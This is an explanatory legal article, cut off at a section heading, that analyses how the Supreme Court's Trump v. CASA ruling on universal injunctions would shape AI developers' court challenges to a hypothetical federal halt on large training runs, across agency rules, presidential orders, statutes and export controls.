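# Legal remedies against a federal halt on AI development after Trump v. CASA

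## What Trump v. CASA decided and what a federal AI halt would be

A federal AI halt is a binding U.S. government measure that forbids some or all AI developers to train or release models of a stated kind. Developers, their suppliers and the states where they operate could challenge such a measure in federal court. Before *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), a single successful challenger could often get an order that stopped the government from enforcing a measure against anyone in the country. On June 27, 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court held in that case, by a vote of six to three, that federal courts probably have no power to issue such orders. The case concerned citizenship, but its rule about remedies applies to federal policies in general, so it affects how much a successful challenge to an AI halt would help firms that did not sue.

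In a hypothetical measure, called the sample halt here, the federal government bars training runs above a fixed amount of computing unless the developer has a permit. The bar applies to five large developers (A to E), many small ones, and the cloud companies that rent them hardware. Developer A sues. A judge in a federal district court, the lowest level of the federal courts, finds that A will probably win and orders the government not to enforce the bar against A while the case continues. A restarts its run. Developer B has the same chips, plans and legal objection, but did not sue. The question is whether B may restart too.

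After CASA, an injunction won by A does not protect B by default, so B has to find another route to the same protection. Whether a halt would be lawful is a separate question. Remedies matter only to a challenger with a serious case, so this section assumes that A has one.

### Injunctions, parties and standing

The order that A obtained is an injunction, a court order that tells a party to do something or to stop doing it. Here the party is the government, through the officials who enforce the halt. Like the orders in CASA, it is a preliminary injunction, which lasts only while the judge decides the case. Injunctions belong to a branch of law called equity, and the history of equity decided CASA. Equity developed in the English Court of Chancery to help people for whom the ordinary courts had no adequate remedy.

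The parties to a lawsuit are those who bring it and those they sue. To bring one, a plaintiff needs standing, which means an injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. Developer A has standing because the halt stops a run it has planned. A cloud company that the halt bars from hosting such runs also has standing. A start-up whose largest planned run is far below the threshold probably does not, even if its founders strongly object to the halt.

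A universal injunction bars the government from enforcing a policy against anyone, whether or not they sued. Many lawyers call this a "nationwide injunction", and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. CASA, Inc. and Nationwide Injunctions During the Second Trump Administration* (2025) keeps that name. The justices preferred "universal" because the defining feature is whom the injunction protects, not where it applies. If a company runs data centers in Texas, Iowa and Virginia, an ordinary injunction from a court in California can protect it in all three states. That order applies nationwide but is still party-specific relief, because it protects only the company that sued.

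Universal injunctions were rare for most of American history. William Barr, as attorney general, put the total for the 20th century at 27. The Congressional Research Service found 86 cases in the first Trump administration, 28 under President Biden, and 34 between January 20, 2025 and the day of the CASA decision. Other counts differ because no statute or court rule defines the term.

### The birthright citizenship cases

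CASA arose from Executive Order 14160, which directed federal agencies to stop issuing or accepting citizenship documents for some children born in the United States. The order applied to children whose mother was in the country unlawfully, or lawfully but only temporarily, and whose father was neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.

Individuals, organizations and states sued in Maryland, Massachusetts and Washington state. The three district judges each concluded that the order was probably unlawful, and they barred officials from applying it to anyone. Three courts of appeals declined to suspend those injunctions.

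The government then asked the Supreme Court only for partial stays, which would leave the injunctions in force for the plaintiffs and lift them for everybody else. Because it did not ask the Court to find the order lawful, the justices never reached the citizenship question. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, called the request gamesmanship. A government defending an AI halt could likewise accept for the time being that A may train, and contest only whether the injunction also protects B, C, D and E.

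### The test of history

Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority, which included Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch and Kavanaugh. She reasoned that federal courts can issue universal injunctions only if Congress has given them the power to do so. The only possible source of that power is the Judiciary Act of 1789, which gave the federal courts jurisdiction over "all suits in equity". Under *Grupo Mexicano* (1999), that grant covers only the kinds of remedy that courts of equity traditionally gave when the country was founded. A modern remedy need not match one of those exactly, but it must be analogous to one.

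The U.S. Supreme Court found no historical counterpart to the universal injunction. Chancery suits were between particular people, and the Chancellor's remedies typically applied only to them. American courts followed that practice. In *Scott v. Donald* (1897), state officials had confiscated a man's alcohol, and he asked for an injunction covering everyone in his position. The Court allowed one only between the named parties.

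Two later cases are more comparable to an industry-wide halt. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the justices objected to an injunction that benefited bidders for government contracts across the country who had not joined the lawsuit. In 1963, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., issued what some scholars regard as the first universal injunction. It protected the whole electric motor and generator industry, not just the firms that had sued the Secretary of Labor. The *CASA* majority considered 1963 far too late to count as tradition. Even the earlier examples that some historians propose, from 1913 onward, came more than a century after the founding.

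The Court held only that universal injunctions "likely" exceed the power of federal courts, because it was ruling on a request for temporary relief. But elsewhere in the opinion Barrett writes without qualification that the courts lack the authority. She framed the question as one about any executive or legislative policy, so her reasoning does not depend on citizenship or executive orders and would also apply to a halt enacted by Congress.

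The plaintiffs traced the universal injunction to the bill of peace, a form of group litigation in which the Court of Chancery settled a claim shared by many people in one suit. In a 1676 case, a parson sued the lead miners of a parish, and the miners named four of their number to defend the suit for all of them. Barrett answered that such groups were small and cohesive, while a universal injunction reaches everyone a policy affects. She added that the decree in a bill of peace bound every member of the group, present or not.

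A suit for a universal injunction does not bind people who are not parties to it. If A asks for the injunction and loses, B can ask for it in another court the next day, and so can C. In a bill of peace, A's loss would also have bound B.

In the majority's account, the bill of peace survives as the class action. Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a few plaintiffs represent a group if the group is too large for everyone to join the suit, its members share common questions of law or fact, the representatives' claims are typical of the group's, and the representatives will adequately protect the other members. A universal injunction provides the benefit of a class action without any of these checks, which Barrett treated as a further reason to reject it.

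### Complete relief

The plaintiffs also argued that a court of equity may give complete relief, and that only a universal order would provide it in their cases. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted the principle but read it narrowly. Complete relief means fully repairing the plaintiff's own injury, and any benefit to other people must be incidental.

Barrett gives the example of a neighbor who plays loud music at night. If one resident sues and the court orders the music off, the other residents benefit too, because the court can't stop the noise for only one house. But they have no rights under the order, so if the music starts again, any of them who wants it stopped must bring her own suit.

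The harm in the citizenship cases was easier to divide by plaintiff. An injunction that protects one pregnant plaintiff's child gives her complete relief, whether or not it covers other families' children. The sample halt looks similar at first. An order that lets A train repairs A's injury. A gains nothing if B also trains, and may prefer that B not train because they compete.

Some injuries cannot be remedied for one plaintiff alone. The majority's example is a racially gerrymandered electoral map, which a court cannot redraw for a single voter. Even then, complete relief is the most a judge may grant, and the judge may grant less after weighing the burden on the government.

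The states' claims were harder to resolve. They said that the executive order would cost them money and add administrative work in benefit programs. They also said that an injunction limited to children born within their borders would not help, because families move and the states would have to check the parents' immigration status and the state of birth for every child who received certain benefits. The government proposed narrower injunctions. One would have blocked the policy inside the plaintiff states, including for children born elsewhere who lived there, and another would have made the affected children eligible for federally funded welfare benefits. The Court chose neither and left the matter to the lower courts.

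A's judgment legally protects A, but B cannot use it to stop the government from arguing the same point again. In private litigation, a court can sometimes stop a defendant from rearguing an issue it has already lost against someone else. The Court ruled in *United States v. Mendoza* (1984) that this doctrine does not work against the United States, and Barrett repeated the rule in a footnote. B can show its own judge the opinion in A's case, and the judge may find it persuasive, but a district court's opinion does not bind even other judges in the same district.

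The plaintiffs also argued that universal injunctions protect people quickly, treat them equally and spare the courts many repetitive suits. The government replied that a challenger needs to win only once while the government has to win everywhere, which encourages plaintiffs to look for a friendly judge. Both arguments would apply to an AI halt, which five large developers could each challenge in any of several courts. Barrett considered these policy arguments irrelevant because she thought history had already settled whether courts have the power to issue such injunctions.

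A stay also requires, among other things, irreparable harm to the party asking for it. The majority found that the universal injunctions caused this harm by exceeding the courts' authority and keeping the executive from enforcing its policy against people outside the case. The Court stayed the three injunctions only to the extent that they were broader than necessary to give complete relief to each plaintiff with standing. It told the lower courts to narrow them accordingly and kept the citizenship policy from taking effect for another 30 days.

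### The dissent

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, objected mainly that the majority had misunderstood equity. She argued that the Judiciary Act adopted equity as a system that judges had built to be flexible, not as a fixed list of the remedies used in 1789. She read the bills of peace as proof that courts could help people outside the suit. She also cited 19th-century taxpayer suits, in which one taxpayer could sometimes stop the collection of a tax from a whole community, and 20th-century orders such as the one in *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925). In *Pierce*, two private schools won an injunction against an Oregon schooling law, and the injunction protected other schools too. She warned that under the majority's rule, constitutional guarantees would in practice mean little for anyone who has not sued.

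The U.S. Supreme Court majority replied that equity is flexible only within its traditional boundaries. It said state courts began granting the broad taxpayer remedy in the mid-19th century, too late to show what Congress meant in 1789. It added that nobody in the later federal cases had asked the Court to decide whether universal relief was proper.

Sotomayor made a stronger argument that the majority applied its historical test inconsistently. The English Chancery could not enjoin the Crown or its officers, so a strict test would rule out even an injunction that protects only the plaintiff against the government. Barrett answered that equity had long restrained individual officers from wrongful acts. But the cases she cites in support of suits against state officials date from 1824 to 1873, well after the Judiciary Act, so Sotomayor has some reason to ask why those cases count and the taxpayer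 suits do not. The answer depends on how closely a modern remedy must resemble a historical one, and the majority's view on that question is now the law.

Jackson also wrote separately. According to the majority, she argued that courts must be able to order the executive to obey the law toward everyone. Barrett replied that the executive's duty to follow the law does not give judges unlimited power to enforce it.

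Even the dissent might not have helped B much. Sotomayor conceded that there may be good reasons to refuse a universal injunction in the typical case, when reasonable judges could disagree on the merits and nobody faces extraordinary and imminent harm. She thought those reasons did not apply to the citizenship order because it was so plainly unconstitutional. A permit rule for very large training runs would probably divide judges, and a developer would struggle to argue that a delayed run is as serious a harm as a newborn's loss of citizenship.

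### What the Court left open

The majority marked several limits to its own ruling, some of them in footnotes. As of June 27, 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court had left these matters undecided:

- **Vacatur.** The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), the main statute under which people challenge federal agencies, tells courts to "set aside" unlawful agency action. Challengers read this as a power to cancel the action itself, so that it binds no one. Footnote 10 leaves open whether the APA gives courts that power, though Justice Kavanaugh's concurrence mentions the route as one that plaintiffs may try.
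- **Classes.** The majority named Rule 23 as the proper channel for group relief. It did not decide whether a nationwide class could meet the rule's conditions in these cases, and Justice Alito's concurrence warns judges against certifying such classes loosely.
- **States.** The Court did not say whether states may sue on the strength of their residents' rights (footnote 2), nor how broad an injunction must be to repair a state's own losses.
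- **Associations.** The government disputed whether an organization can win relief for members whom its complaint does not identify. Footnote 2 passes over that as well. For AI firms the question would matter as soon as a trade group sued.
- **The Constitution.** The decision interprets the Judiciary Act alone. Footnote 4 takes no view on the government's further argument that Article III of the Constitution, which confines federal courts to actual cases and controversies, forbids universal relief.

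Congress could undo CASA by passing a statute that authorizes universal injunctions if the only obstacle is the Judiciary Act of 1789, but not if Article III also forbids them. Justice Thomas, in a concurrence that Justice Gorsuch joined, said that such a statute would raise serious constitutional questions.

### How real a halt is

On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that can easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry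 out the disempowerment of humanity.

Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that developers would afterwards have to submit plans before development and win approval before public deployment, which resembles the permit in the sample halt. Companies that broke the rules would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. With penalties like those, B's managers would be very unlikely to restart a run relying on an injunction that named only A.

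The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. A narrower bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of individual AI systems that it deems capable of causing catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

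On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a voluntary one-page accord on AI safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Its text mentions future laws or regulations only vaguely. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors, and Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). None of this forbids a training run, so a court has nothing to enjoin. As of early December 2026, the federal government does not appear to have ordered a general halt.

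The federal government has, however, used compulsion against a single developer. In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that barred it from letting any foreign citizen, in any country, use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and threatened criminal charges (PYMNTS, *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, 2026). The letter gave no specific details of the national security concern behind it, according to Reuters' *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026). Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers (DiMolfetta, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, 2026).

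That order restricted access to finished models but not training, and its only target was Anthropic. If Anthropic had sued and won, an injunction protecting it alone would have removed the whole restriction, so CASA would not have limited its relief. The sample halt binds dozens of firms, so an injunction protecting one firm would leave the rest bound.

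## How the legal form of a halt decides which remedies are open

The sample halt could be an agency rule, an agency order to one firm, a presidential order, an act of Congress or informal pressure. Developer A might lose the same training run in every case, but the form determines whom A can sue, in which court, and whether a win could also lift the halt for developer B.

A challenger needs a court with jurisdiction, a waiver of the government's immunity from suit, and a cause of action, which is a legal right to ask for relief. All three are easy to find against most agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) explains that a general statute gives federal district courts jurisdiction over claims under federal law. Congress amended the APA in 1976 to let people sue the United States for relief other than money damages.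 The APA also gives a cause of action to anyone aggrieved by "final agency action" who has no other adequate remedy in a court.

Where the APA does not apply, a challenger can still seek an injunction under courts' traditional equity powers, but CASA limits that injunction to complete relief for the plaintiff. Only the APA and a few similar statutes let courts "set aside" the government's action itself, which might free firms that did not sue. Much of the argument about a halt's legal form is therefore about whether the APA applies.

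### An agency rule

If the Commerce Department publishes the sample halt as a rule, A can sue the department and its secretary in federal district court under the APA. A can argue that the rule exceeds the department's statutory power, violates the Constitution, was issued without a required procedure such as public comment, or is "arbitrary and capricious", which usually means that the department did not reason adequately. The judge owes no deference to the department's reading of its statutory power, as the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright* (2024).

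A can ask for an injunction that protects itself. It can also ask for a section 705 stay, which postpones the rule while the case continues, and for vacatur, which cancels the rule when the case ends. A stay and vacatur apply to the rule itself, so they may free B from it too, though the Supreme Court has not settled whether the APA allows that.

All of this depends on final agency action. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court set two conditions for it. The agency must have finished making its decision, so a draft rule does not count. The action must also determine rights or obligations, or have legal consequences. A published ban with penalties meets both conditions, while a speech by the commerce secretary about the dangers of large models meets neither. A report recommending a ban to the President probably does not qualify either.

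A can sue without first starting a forbidden run and waiting for prosecutors. Courts also ask whether a dispute is ripe, meaning ready for decision, and a rule is usually ripe at once if firms must either comply or risk serious penalties. A is also under no legal pressure to sue quickly. The default deadline for suing is six years, and under *Corner Post* (2024) that period starts when the rule injures the plaintiff, so a start-up founded ten years after the rule could still challenge it.

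The suit must challenge a particular action. A judge will not hear a general complaint about the administration's AI policy, even if that policy is why nobody is training models.

### An order to one firm

The APA's definition of agency action includes orders, sanctions and the denial of a license. If Commerce refuses A a permit, A can sue over the refusal in district court much as it would over a rule. A letter is harder to classify. The department has decided nothing if it writes only that it is reviewing A's plans. But if it writes that A must stop or face penalties, A has a good argument that the letter meets both *Bennett* conditions, whatever its heading.

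When an order binds only A, an injunction for A and vacatur of the order have much the same effect. But Commerce could also halt the whole industry by sending separate orders by letter to A, B, C, D and E. A judgment cancelling A's order would then leave the other four in force. The developers could argue that the letters all carry out one unwritten rule, and that the court should set aside that rule. They would have to show that the department had adopted the rule as a final decision, which is difficult without a document.

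The department might also withdraw A's letter once A sues. Normally a defendant cannot end a case by stopping the disputed conduct unless it is absolutely clear that the conduct will not recur. Some appeals courts are more willing to accept this assurance from the government than from a private party, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the court then dismissed the case, A would be free to train, but B would have no ruling to cite in its own case.

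### A presidential order

The Supreme Court decided in a dispute about the 1990 census that the APA does not cover the President, although a literal reading of the Act might include him. The Act defines an agency as "each authority of the Government of the United States" and lists exceptions, among them Congress and the courts, but not the President.

The Commerce Department assigned 922,819 overseas military personnel to their home states in the census, which shifted one seat in the House of Representatives from Massachusetts to Washington State. Massachusetts sued, and O'Connor (1992), in *Franklin v. Massachusetts*, gave two reasons why the state could not challenge the count under the APA. First, the commerce secretary's census report was not final, because the President could still tell her to change it, and only his statement to Congress determined the seats. Second, the President's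 statement was final in the ordinary sense, but it was not the act of an agency. The Court would not apply the APA to the President unless Congress expressly said so, out of respect for the separation of powers.

Under *Franklin*, a process that ends in a presidential decision can escape APA review entirely. *Dalton v. Specter* (Rehnquist, 1994) applied that rule to the closure of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard. The defense secretary recommended closures, an independent commission held hearings and revised the list, and the President had to accept or reject the list as a whole. The plaintiffs argued that the secretary and the commission had violated the required procedures. But those steps were not final, and the President's decision was not agency action, so the APA allowed review of neither. If Congress let Commerce propose a computing threshold and left the President to adopt or reject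 it, the same reasoning would probably put both steps beyond APA review.

The shipyard's defenders also argued that the breach of the statute was a breach of the Constitution. The majority rejected this argument because an official who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution.

Some scholars and judges think *Franklin* was a mistake. Kovacs (2020) points out in *Constraining the Statutory President* that agencies must give notice, take comments and explain themselves before they bind the public, while a President exercising statutory power need not. But *Franklin* is still the law, and it gives a President who wants a durable halt some reason to sign it himself.

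### The agency's implementing step

A President cannot personally review permit applications or inspect data centers. Just Security's *Pathways to "Universal" Relief After Trump v. CASA* describes presidential orders that work without later agency action as very rare. Even the citizenship order in CASA directed agencies to write guidance. Plaintiffs therefore look for an agency document that carries out the order, or wait for one, and sue over that. Just Security's *After CASA* recommended this to the citizenship plaintiffs within days of the ruling, citing *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., doubted that basing a regulation on an executive order shields it from the APA.

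Courts disagree about whether *Franklin* protects an agency rule that carries out a President's order. President Biden ordered a $15 hourly minimum wage for federal contractors, and several states sued over the Labor Department rule that put it into effect. The trial judge held that *Franklin* protected the rule to the extent it carried out the President's decisions. In 2024 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, reversed. The majority reasoned that the rule was final agency action and that the APA has no exception for rules that a President ordered. It then found the rule arbitrary because the department had not considered alternatives to the $15 wage.

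The dissenting judge thought it absurd to fault the department for this, since it had no power to change the figure. The D.C. appeals court had reasoned similarly in *Sherley v. Sebelius* (2012), a case about the National Institutes of Health. The Ninth Circuit majority feared that, under this reasoning, a President could protect any rule from review by ordering an agency to write it.

A Harvard Law Review comment on the case, *Nebraska v. Su* (2025), proposes a test based on whom Congress gave the power to. If Congress gave it to the President and he made the decision himself, *Franklin* should apply, even if an agency does the paperwork. If Congress gave the power to an agency, or the President left a choice to one, the APA should apply. The government made a similar argument when it asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case.

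This distinction could decide a challenge to an AI halt. The Defense Production Act, one possible legal basis for a halt, gives its powers to the President. If he set the threshold under that Act and Commerce copied it into a rule, the government would have a respectable argument that the threshold is exempt from review for arbitrariness. That argument would be much weaker if Commerce itself chose the threshold, the exemptions or the permit conditions. Even the Ninth Circuit dissent would have let courts review choices that the President left to the department. A developer would therefore have a stronger case against the parts of a halt that the agency wrote.

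### Claims that an official acted beyond any legal power

If no agency has acted, A can still sue the officials who would enforce the President's order, claiming that they are acting *ultra vires* ("beyond the powers"). Lawyers also call this nonstatutory review, because no statute creates the right to sue. This kind of suit is much older than the APA. In *American School of Magnetic Healing v. McAnnulty* (1902), the Supreme Court held that courts can generally give relief when an official breaks the law and injures someone.

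Lawfare's *NRC v. Texas and Nonstatutory Review of Executive Action* notes that injunctions in these cases probably have to target lower officials, because the Supreme Court has strongly indicated that judges may not enjoin the President. A would therefore sue the attorney general or the commerce secretary in a district court and seek an injunction, which CASA would confine to A.

The government can quickly change the form of a measure, as it did in a dispute with Harvard University. In May 2025 the Department of Homeland Security revoked the university's permission to host international students. Harvard sued under the APA and in equity, and won a temporary order. On June 4 President Trump issued a proclamation to block the students from entering the country. Harvard added a claim in equity against the proclamation, and the judge barred the executive branch from implementing it. An AI developer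 that sued only under the APA could face the same maneuver, so it would be wise to plead both claims from the start.

Claims against an agency are much harder to win on this ground if Congress has limited judicial review. In the main precedent, *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958), the Supreme Court allowed a suit despite such limits because a labor board had violated a specific prohibition in its own statute. The Court kept that exception very narrow in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). The commission had licensed a private site in West Texas to store spent nuclear fuel. Texas and a local land company argued that the commission had no authority to license storage away from a reactor, and the Fifth Circuit agreed and cancelled the license.

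The justices reversed, six to three, without deciding whether the license was lawful. A claim of this kind succeeds only if the agency acted entirely outside its delegated powers and against a specific prohibition in a statute, and only if the challenger had no other adequate route to court. The Court quoted an older description of such claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass". Texas and the company had relabeled an ordinary argument about what the statute allowed. They also had another route, because anyone who asks to join a licensing proceeding can go to court over either a refusal or the final license. Texas never asked to join, while the company asked, was refused, and lost its appeal.

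It is less clear whether this strict test applies to presidential orders. Farah (2025) reported in *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions* that at least two legal experts thought the ruling might limit challenges to unlawful executive action more generally. Lawfare disagreed, arguing that courts have long been more generous when the defendant's authority comes from the President or the claim is constitutional. In a November brief to the D.C. appeals court, the ACLU of D.C. (2025) likewise urged judges to use the ordinary *McAnnulty* standard where no statute limits review of the President's decision.

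Lawfare's reading fits the opinion better. The justices worried that litigants would use these claims to get around statutes that restrict judicial review, and the APA leaves the President out rather than restricting review of his actions. But A would still face *Dalton*, which held that if a statute leaves a decision to the President's discretion, courts will not review how he used it. A would have to show that he had no power to order a halt at all, or that the halt violates the Constitution. *Reviewing Presidential Orders* (Manheim and Watts, 2019) found that precedent did not give courts anything close to a coherent framework for such cases.

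### An act of Congress

If Congress itself bans large training runs, A sues the officials who enforce the ban, usually in district court. A has fewer arguments than it would against an agency, because Congress does not need to take public comments or give reasons, and is not bound by earlier statutes, which it can amend. A has to show that the ban violates the Constitution.

A court cannot vacate the ban. The APA lets courts set aside agency action, and Congress is not an agency. More basically, judges decide disputes between parties and have no general power to repeal laws. In *Massachusetts v. Mellon* (1923), the Supreme Court explained that a court faced with an unconstitutional statute disregards it and, if necessary, stops an official from acting on it. The statute stays on the books, so officials could still enforce it against B unless B won its own injunction, belonged to a class that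 had won relief, or could rely on a binding decision from a higher court.

Rules made under the statute are different because an agency wrote them, so a court can set one aside if it goes further than the statute allows or if the statute is unconstitutional. The bill that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar proposed would first impose a pause by statute and then have a new agency make rules. During the pause, there would be no rule to vacate. Once the agency had made rules, a court could vacate them, but that could bring the pause back if the law allows development only once rules exist.

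### Informal pressure and voluntary pledges

Officials may also slow AI development without ordering anything. For example, a company that left the voluntary accord of September 2026 would not break any law. Courts usually have nothing to review under the APA in such cases. They have refused to review press releases and agencies' negotiating positions, and guidance that does not legally bind the public is often not final agency action.

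Standing is also a problem, because if B pauses under a pledge it signed, the government can argue that B injured itself. B has a stronger case if an official threatened it. It could then sue that official in equity, arguing that the threat violated the Constitution, and an injunction would stop the official from carrying out the threat against B. But B would need evidence that the threat caused the pause, and a firm that depends on the government for contracts, licenses or electricity may not want to present that evidence.

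Pressure often leads to a formal act, which makes the case easier. If Commerce denied B a license because B had refused to sign the pledge, B could challenge the denial.

### The export control exemption

Congress can exempt agency actions from the APA, and it has done so for export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June 2026. Section 4821 of title 50, *Administrative procedure* in the U.S. Code (2024), provides that, with two exceptions, "functions exercised" under the export control statute are not subject to sections 551, 553 through 559, and 701 through 706 of title 5. Those sections contain nearly everything a challenger would want from the APA. Section 553 requires notice and comment for new rules, section 702 creates the right to sue, section 705 allows a stay, and section 706 allows a court to set the action aside.

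Two 2022 decisions of the D.C. appeals court show what judicial review remains when Congress has withdrawn review under the APA. FedEx had paid penalties for shipping goods to restricted buyers, and it argued that Commerce had no power to punish it for unknowingly helping others break the rules. It wanted the court to apply the usual standard because Congress had withdrawn only APA review, not all judicial review. *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (Millett 2022) rejected this and held that a challenger must show that the department plainly violated a clear limit set by Congress, not just that it made an ordinary error of law.

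Eleven days later, a Chinese textile company lost under the same standard. Commerce had cited forced labor in Xinjiang when it put the company on a list of firms that may not receive American exports. The provision that creates the list refers to threats such as weapons proliferation and terrorism but does not mention human rights. Katsas (2022), in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, relied on a separate clause that lets the secretary take any other necessary action the law does not prohibit. He added that courts give the executive extra deference on foreign policy and national security.

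Suppose Commerce issued the sample halt as an export control, and A objected that training a model in Iowa exports nothing. Under the APA a judge would decide for herself what the statute means, but under the 2022 cases A would have to show that the department had violated a clear prohibition, and the department would point to the same catch-all clause. A could argue that a purely domestic ban is not a function under the export statute, so the APA exemption doesn't apply. That argument is plausible, but a judge might well see it as the same question about the department's power and apply the strict standard to it.

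The gap between the two kinds of review has also grown. In 2022 judges still deferred to agencies in ordinary APA cases, so the exemption disadvantaged challengers less than it does after *Loper Bright*.

A developer can still bring constitutional claims, because courts require a very clear statement before they conclude that Congress has barred them. The district court considered FedEx's constitutional claim but rejected it. A successful claim, though, would win an injunction only for A. An export control would do more than any other form an agency could choose to keep one developer's victory from helping the others.

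### Laws that send the case to another court

The government might enforce a halt through contracts, for example by cancelling A's federal contracts if A trains above the threshold. A could sue for breach of contract under the Tucker Act, but a large claim would belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly awards money. In *Department of Education v. California* (2025), a dispute over cancelled teacher-training grants, the Supreme Court found the government likely to succeed in arguing that the APA does not let a district court enforce a contractual obligation to pay. A could therefore recover what the government owed it and still be unable to train without losing its contracts. To get an injunction, A would have to challenge the policy behind the cancellation as unlawful, without asking the judge to enforce the contract.

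Other statutes send cases directly to a court of appeals. The Hobbs Act does this for certain orders of several agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Under it, a "party aggrieved" by a final order has 60 days to file a petition, compared with six years under the APA. Congress could apply the same process to a new AI agency. Some laws name a single court, as the Clean Air Act does in sending challenges to national rules to the D.C. Circuit.

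Texas lost the nuclear case because it was not a "party" to the licensing proceeding. The APA lets any aggrieved person sue, but the Hobbs Act requires a "party," which the Supreme Court read to mean someone who took part in the agency's own proceeding. For a nuclear license, that meant the applicant or someone the commission had formally admitted, and Texas had only sent comments. The Court left open whether comments might be enough when an agency is writing a general rule.

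If AI permits worked like nuclear licenses, developer A could appeal the denial of its own application, but developer B could not appeal A's denial unless the agency had let B into the proceeding. A general rule would be better for both because one appeals court could set it aside for everyone. But developers would have to comment on the draft rule and file any challenge quickly, perhaps before they knew which of their training runs the rule would stop.

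### Forms and remedies

The table assumes that the challenger has standing and wins. "B" is a developer that did not sue.

| Form of the halt | Whom A sues | Legal basis | Court | Main remedy | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential order alone | Officials who enforce it | Equity: no legal power, or the Constitution | District court | Injunction for A | None by default |
| Agency rule | The agency and its head | APA | District court | Injunction, section 705 stay or vacatur | A stay or vacatur may free B |
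| Agency rule under the export control statute | Commerce officials | Equity: clear excess of power, or the Constitution | District court | Injunction for A | None by default |
| Agency rule under an exclusive-review statute | The agency or the United States | The review statute | Court of appeals, often within 60 days | Order setting the rule aside | May free B |
| Agency order to A alone | The agency and its head | APA, unless a statute exempts the order | Usually district court | Order set aside, or injunction for A | Any separate order to B stays in force |
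| Act of Congress | Officials who enforce it | The Constitution | Usually district court | Injunction for A; vacatur only of rules made under the act | None by default |
| Cancelled federal contract | The United States | Tucker Act | Court of Federal Claims | Money | None |
| Informal threat | The official who made it | The Constitution | District court | Injunction against carrying out the threat | None by default |
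| Voluntary pledge | Usually nobody | None | None | A can leave the pledge | B can leave it too |

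## Relief for a single developer

If developer A wins, it can count on an injunction for itself against most forms of halt. But A can't train a large model alone. It rents computing from a cloud company, buys chips, and may share the work with a university. If the halt still binds all of these suppliers and partners, A could have nowhere to run its model despite the injunction.

Party-specific relief differs from complete relief, which is the most an injunction may give after CASA. An order can protect only the plaintiff and still fail to repair its whole injury. Suppose an order forbids the government to penalize developer A but leaves A's cloud provider exposed to penalties. A still cannot train. If the order also lets the provider host A's run, A's relief is complete. It is still party-specific, because the provider gains only permission to serve A. If the order also lets another developer,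 B, train, it goes beyond A's injury, which CASA does not allow.

Most arguments over the wording of A's injunction would therefore be about where A's injury ends.

### Suppliers and partners

The sample halt binds cloud companies directly. If the judge orders the government only "not to enforce the permit rule against A", the order would not cover A's cloud provider, which could still be penalized for hosting a run without a permit. The provider would probably refuse to host the run, and A would be no better off than before it sued.

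Developer A should ask for an order that also bars the government from penalizing anyone for supplying it with computing. Such an order is consistent with CASA because A's own injury would continue without that protection. The same provider would still violate the halt if it hosted a run for developer B.

The government could object that A has data centers of its own. If those are large enough for the planned run, A does not need the provider, and the judge can leave the provider out of the order. The government could also object that the provider has standing to bring its own suit. That objection is weaker, since complete relief depends on what repairs A's injury, not on who else might have a claim. As a simple precaution, the provider could join A's suit as a second plaintiff, which would give it rights of its own under the order. If it stays out, it depends on A to go back to court if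 officials threaten it, and by then A might have settled or moved to another cloud company.

The sample halt does not cover chip makers, but a broader one could forbid them to deliver chips for runs without a permit. If A already has the chips it needs, that ban would not stop its run, so the injunction would not need to cover the supplier. If the run needs a shipment due next month, A could show the judge the contract and ask for an exception for that shipment. A would find it harder to get an exception for the chip maker's own suppliers, because it would have to prove that each additional company is necessary to the run.

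A university laboratory training a model jointly with A is in much the same position as the cloud provider. The order can let the laboratory do its share of the joint run, but should not let it start a separate run above the threshold, because blocking that run does not harm A.

The hardest case is a joint project between A and B. If they planned a shared model before the halt, A can argue that its relief is incomplete unless B may do its part. A judge would be much more suspicious of a partnership formed after A won. The useful test would be whether A needs B to complete the training run or B joined only to benefit from A's injunction.

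### Subsidiaries, customers and future models

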